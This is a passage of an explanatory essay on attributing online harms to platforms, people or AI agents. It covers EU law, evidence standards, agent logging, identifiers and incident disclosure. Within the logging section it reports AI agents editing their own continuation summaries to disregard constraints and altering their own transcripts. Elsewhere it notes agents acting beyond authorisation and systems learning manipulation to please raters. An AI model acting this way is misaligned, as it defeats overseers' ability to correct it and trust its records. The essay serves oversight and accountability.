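The companies meant to keep people watching, but the Los Angeles jury did not have to find that they meant to harm children. Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. Punitive damages require more, but in California conscious disregard for people's safety can be enough. Documents showing that staff reported a harm and managers then left the feature alone are good evidence of such disregard. The verdicts are therefore better evidence of what juries believed the companies knew than of what the companies wanted.

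### What regulators have found about X

Regulators can demand the records that researchers lack. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require a very large platform to explain how its recommender system works. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes. A year later it widened its investigation of X to include the risks of a Grok-based recommender system.

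Prosecutors in Paris opened a criminal investigation in 2025 into whether somebody had manipulated X's algorithm, and they searched the company's French office in February 2026. X denied the allegation and called the investigation politically motivated. The search reflects what prosecutors suspect, but neither it nor the July 2024 break proves that anyone deliberately biased the algorithm.

The Commission has so far reached no formal conclusions about how X ranks posts. Bekavac and Mayer report that its preliminary findings of July 2024 called the blue checkmark deceptive, because it looks like a sign of verification but anyone can buy it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, involving the checkmark, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It found that X had failed to give researchers data they were entitled to, which helps to explain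 why outsiders know so little about the ranking.

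## How strong the evidence must be, and who holds it

The records that X withheld would help show whether anyone designed its feed to favour certain posts. How much any record helps depends on what the rival explanations predict, and the table lists the predictions of the five explanations for the flood of hostile posts about the town's hospital. A changed objective means somebody changes what the ranking system or the agent optimises, for example by giving replies no weight.

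| Explanation | Timing | Instructions | Code changes | Response to a changed objective | Internal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People direct the accounts | Accounts start and stop together | The organisers' messages name the target | None needed | The attacks continue even if they draw no replies | The organisers know, but the platform may not |
| The platform chose it | Exposure jumps when a change goes live | Staff ask for more heated posts | A rule or weight with a matching date | Staff find another way to restore the effect | Managers discussed the effect beforehand |
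| Side effect of ranking | Exposure grows as the model retrains, or jumps after an unrelated change | Staff ask only for engagement | None aimed at hostile posts | Hostile posts lose reach | Nobody knew at first |
| An agent exceeded its instructions | Posts begin after somebody launches the agent | The goal is harmless and nothing authorises attacks | None needed | An agent seeking replies stops attacking | The agent's logs show the attacks, but the operator may not have read them |
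| Users are angry | Posts follow the news, and people are angry offline too | None | None needed | People stay angry, though fewer users may see their posts | Staff find nothing unusual about the accounts |

Timing is the easiest evidence to get, but it rarely does much to narrow down the explanations. A campaign, an agent and angry residents might all start posting on the day the council announces the closure. A code change that matches the timing suggests the platform is the cause, but the absence of one fits the other four explanations about equally well.

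Testing a changed objective can also mislead, because it shows how an effect arises but not whether anyone intended it. If a manager had raised the weight on replies to spread hostile posts, cutting that weight would reduce the posts' reach just as it would if the effect were an accident. To establish intent, an investigator needs instructions and internal messages.

### Combining two findings

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody at the platform designed the flood, so the odds are 1 to 4. She learns that a new rule promoting local disputes went live the day before the flood. She thinks she had a 60% chance of finding such a rule if somebody designed the flood and a 10% chance if nobody did, so the likelihood ratio is 6. She also finds that managers had rejected a proposal to exempt hospital stories from the rule. She puts the chances of that at 30%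 and 10%, a ratio of 3.

final odds = 1/4 × 6 × 3 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%.

She can multiply the ratios only if the findings are independent, meaning that under either explanation, the first finding doesn't change the probability of the second. Suppose the second finding is instead a former employee's statement that the rule existed. She already knew that, and the employee would probably have said the same whatever the rule was for. If the statement has a ratio of only 1.2, the final odds are 1/4 × 6 × 1.2 = 1.8, or 64%. Similarly, when several newspapers report the same leak, the later reports may add little to the first.

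The starting odds also matter. If they are 1 to 19, the two independent findings would raise the probability that the platform designed the flood to only 49%. Nobody knows how often platforms design such floods, so it is better to publish the ratios and let readers apply them to their own starting odds. The ratios are also judgements, because "nobody at the platform designed it" covers four different explanations, and a finding that is very unlikely if users are just angry may be quite likely if the flood is a side effect of the ranking. The structural break in views of Elon Musk's posts, for example, probably has a ratio only slightly above 1.

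The final probability required depends on what someone plans to do with it. At 64%, it is reasonable to ask the platform for its change log but reckless to accuse a named manager.

### What a failed search proves

Finding no AI agents is also evidence, but it is often very weak. Suppose researchers test 10,000 random accounts on a platform of 500 million, using a test that catches half of all AI agents. They check every account the test flags and find no agents.

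If a share *p* of all accounts are agents, each sampled account has a *p*/2 chance of producing a hit. The chance of no hits in 10,000 accounts is (1 − *p*/2)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%. This is the 95% upper limit. If the share were higher, a search like this would have found at least one agent over 95% of the time. But 0.06% of 500 million accounts is 300,000, so a search with no hits is still consistent with about that many agents.

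The sample provides almost no evidence about whether a single agent is on the platform. That agent's account had a 1 in 50,000 chance of being sampled, and the test would then have missed it half the time. To lower the limit to 100 agents, the researchers would have to test about 30 million accounts. Even if they tested every account on the platform, they would have a 50% chance of missing a lone agent.

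The limit also assumes that the test catches half of all agents. Researchers usually measure this rate on known bots, which are probably the carelessly run ones. If the test caught only 5% of well-run agents, the limit for those would be ten times as high, or 3 million accounts.

A targeted search can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose investigators search the town's hospital group for a suspected agent, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is posting there. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, because the chance of finding nothing is 20% if the agent is there and 100% if it isn't. Starting from even odds, the probability that an agent is posting in the group falls to about 17%. This result applies only to the hospital group.

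### Four claims about an account

People often say that a "rogue AI" ran an account when they have shown only that software published the account's posts. It would be clearer to make four separate claims, each with its own minimum evidence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated: software published the posts | Speed, volume or connection records that rule out a person typing | The platform, and sometimes anyone who can see the posts |
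| Autonomous: nobody approved each step | A complete record of messages between the operator and the agent for the period | The operator, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |
| Unauthorised: the agent exceeded what its operator and developer allowed | The instructions in force that day, the developer's rules and an action that falls outside them | The operator and the developer |
| Manipulative in aim: the agent tried to influence people covertly | The agent's plans, and reruns in which it stops misleading people when doing so no longer helps | The developer |

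Each claim in the table generally needs more private evidence than the one above it, but a later claim can be true of an account even when an earlier one is false. For example, an agent whose operator tells it to lie may aim to manipulate people and still be fully authorised.

The Moltbook account that published 4,999 posts in a minute was automated, but nothing more about it is established. Irregular posting times, which Li used to separate people's posts from agents' own, can't establish any of the four. MJ Rathbun was almost certainly automated and probably autonomous, but it is hard to say whether its attack on Scott Shambaugh was unauthorised. The German wiki's agents were clearly doing something unauthorised. The METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the only one with enough of the agents' reasoning to reveal much about their aims, and it had no reruns.

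A warning from a developer's own monitoring software doesn't establish any of the last three claims either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes software that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. According to the guide, a flag is a reason to review what the agent did, not proof that the agent acted against instructions. The software can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

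### When EU law does not require intent

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator may not need to prove that anyone wanted to manipulate people. The first ban in Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques even to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they win approval from the people rating its answers. Williams and colleagues produced this behaviour in experiments with simulated users.

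An exception covers "merely incidental" manipulation, as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps against any reasonably likely significant harm. It therefore still matters what a company knew and what it did about it. A company that never tested for a well-known kind of manipulation would probably have trouble using this exception.

The ban's other conditions are demanding. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *Prohibited practices* that all the conditions must be met.

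It could be hard to prove that a feed led anyone to a harmful decision. The experiments on X's feed found only small average shifts in opinion across hundreds or thousands of people. However, in guidelines that don't bind the courts, the Commission asks only for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, which is less than scientists would usually want. It also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

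The ban may not apply to somebody who runs an agent as a hobby, because the Act's duties for people who use AI systems exclude purely personal, non-professional activity. The agent's provider would still have to comply, even if it had released the software free under an open licence. Research is also exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions, so it could be hard to tell whether an agent that reaches public websites during training is exempt.

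The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, rather than banning a technique. These risks include harm to elections and public debate. They can arise from a service's design, its functioning or the way people use it, so a platform has to consider harmful side effects of its ranking even if nobody intended them.

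Article 34, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, also requires platforms to analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects these risks, including through fake accounts or "automated exploitation". A rogue agent's campaign may not count as intentional manipulation if no person intended it. But the platform would still have to consider it under the broader duty, since it arises from use of the service.

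Platforms must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. These documents could be valuable evidence of what a company knew and when. But a company that expects regulators to read its assessments may write them cautiously, and the Act leaves it room to do so. *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, points out that lawmakers deliberately left the meaning of "systemic risk" open for regulators, researchers and others to work out over time.

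Complying with the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it also complies with the AI Act's ban on manipulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for private records. The coordinator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure.

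A team studying the hospital flood might ask for the number of times the feed showed the posts each day and the results of any ranking experiments the platform ran that month. The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. It can do so if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. Platforms are likely to call many details of their ranking systems trade secrets.

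Researchers have found it harder to get platform data than the Digital Services Act's rules suggest. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that their problems were mostly practical and that the vague definition of systemic risk hadn't stopped them from proposing cases to study. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections and online debate, lists access to public data first among the Act's early difficulties. In 2025 the European Commission fined X partly for withholding data from researchers. Researchers have been able to request private records only since late October 2025, so they have had little time to publish results based on them.

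Article 40 also has limits that better enforcement wouldn't remove. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess the measures against them, so a researcher probably couldn't use Article 40 just to find out who runs one suspicious account. Platforms can also hand over only the data they have, and an agent's instructions and chain of thought are usually stored on its operator's computer or its developer's servers.

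### What an agent's log should contain

Investigators need records of an agent's activity to show anything more than that an account is automated. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal, recommends logs of certain agent inputs and outputs. Investigators can use these logs to link what an agent did to a user's choices, though they may have to combine several logs if one agent continues another's work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* goes further and calls for a record of the whole chain of events, including messages between agents and intermediate results.

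A useful log for the agent that attacked councillors would include the model version, every instruction with its date, the agent's stored memory, each account it opened and everything its operator told it. It should also identify who wrote each instruction. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. An investigator who found one of these edits without knowing who wrote it might have blamed the operator. The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it, since some of the Hugging Face agents altered their own transcripts.

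The strongest objection to detailed logs is privacy. An agent that manages somebody's email may record their passwords, medical appointments and friends' messages. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 heads of security by Trellix, a security company. Most of them counted AI agents as insiders, and 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting incidents caused by insiders, which was the most common answer. Trellix has an interest in making the problem look serious, but this finding concerns the limits on what security companies can do.

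Deleting logs quickly would protect users, but it would also destroy evidence. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost its record of the agents' first edits on the German wiki before the public learned of them. A company could normally delete logs on a short schedule and stop deleting them as soon as anyone reports a possible incident, but this fails if nobody notices the incident before the logs are gone.

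Logs also cost money to store and more to read. Even the Hugging Face investigators had an AI model do most of the reading. A small business with one agent would probably not read its logs until something went wrong.

### Identifiers for agents

Investigators also have to match a log to the right agent. A model's name isn't specific enough, because thousands of agents may run on the same model at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the same point about version labels and hashes, which are short codes calculated from a model's files. Two agents from the same release share both, so the paper calls these "partial identifiers" and prefers unique, cryptographically generated ones.

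Such identifiers would have helped on the German wiki, where researchers couldn't tell how many agents there were. They would also make it possible to stop one agent without shutting down the rest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to an operating system stopping a single program. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because many agents may share one.

An agent that is hiding has no reason to show its identifier. A website that serves only agents could refuse any visitor without one, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that this is harder for services that also have other users. Most users of a social network are people, who have no agent identifier, so an account without one looks normal. Identifiers would therefore be much more useful for tracing agents from cooperative companies than for finding an agent that poses as a nurse.

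Attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and the people they work for. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considers it too early to judge whether such schemes will work at scale, and lists cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering among the difficulties.

### What companies disclose

Most of the evidence about an incident reaches outsiders only if a company publishes it. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only about 14 of the incidents (24%) came with a full account of the cause, and only about seven (12%) came with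 the exact model and version, which anyone outside the company would need to attempt a rerun.

OpenAI's 2026 framework would improve on this if the company follows it. Any employee can flag a possible case, and staff then investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company. In complex cases, they may also notify third parties. Each published report describes what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

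OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish, and it has an interest in how the results look. It may not publish a case even if an employee flags it. Nolan reports that some experts want laws requiring companies to disclose such incidents. A law would remove some of the company's discretion, but unless regulators could inspect the logs themselves, they would still depend on the company to notice incidents and describe them honestly.

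There are reasonable arguments against publishing everything at once. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies may need to warn a product's users before telling the public. He suggested the public catalogue of software security flaws as an imperfect model. A detailed report could also teach others how to repeat an attack, or expose what a user had asked an agent to do.

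OpenAI cautions that its six reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how many runs the company searched, how it chose them and what share of known cases its search could find.
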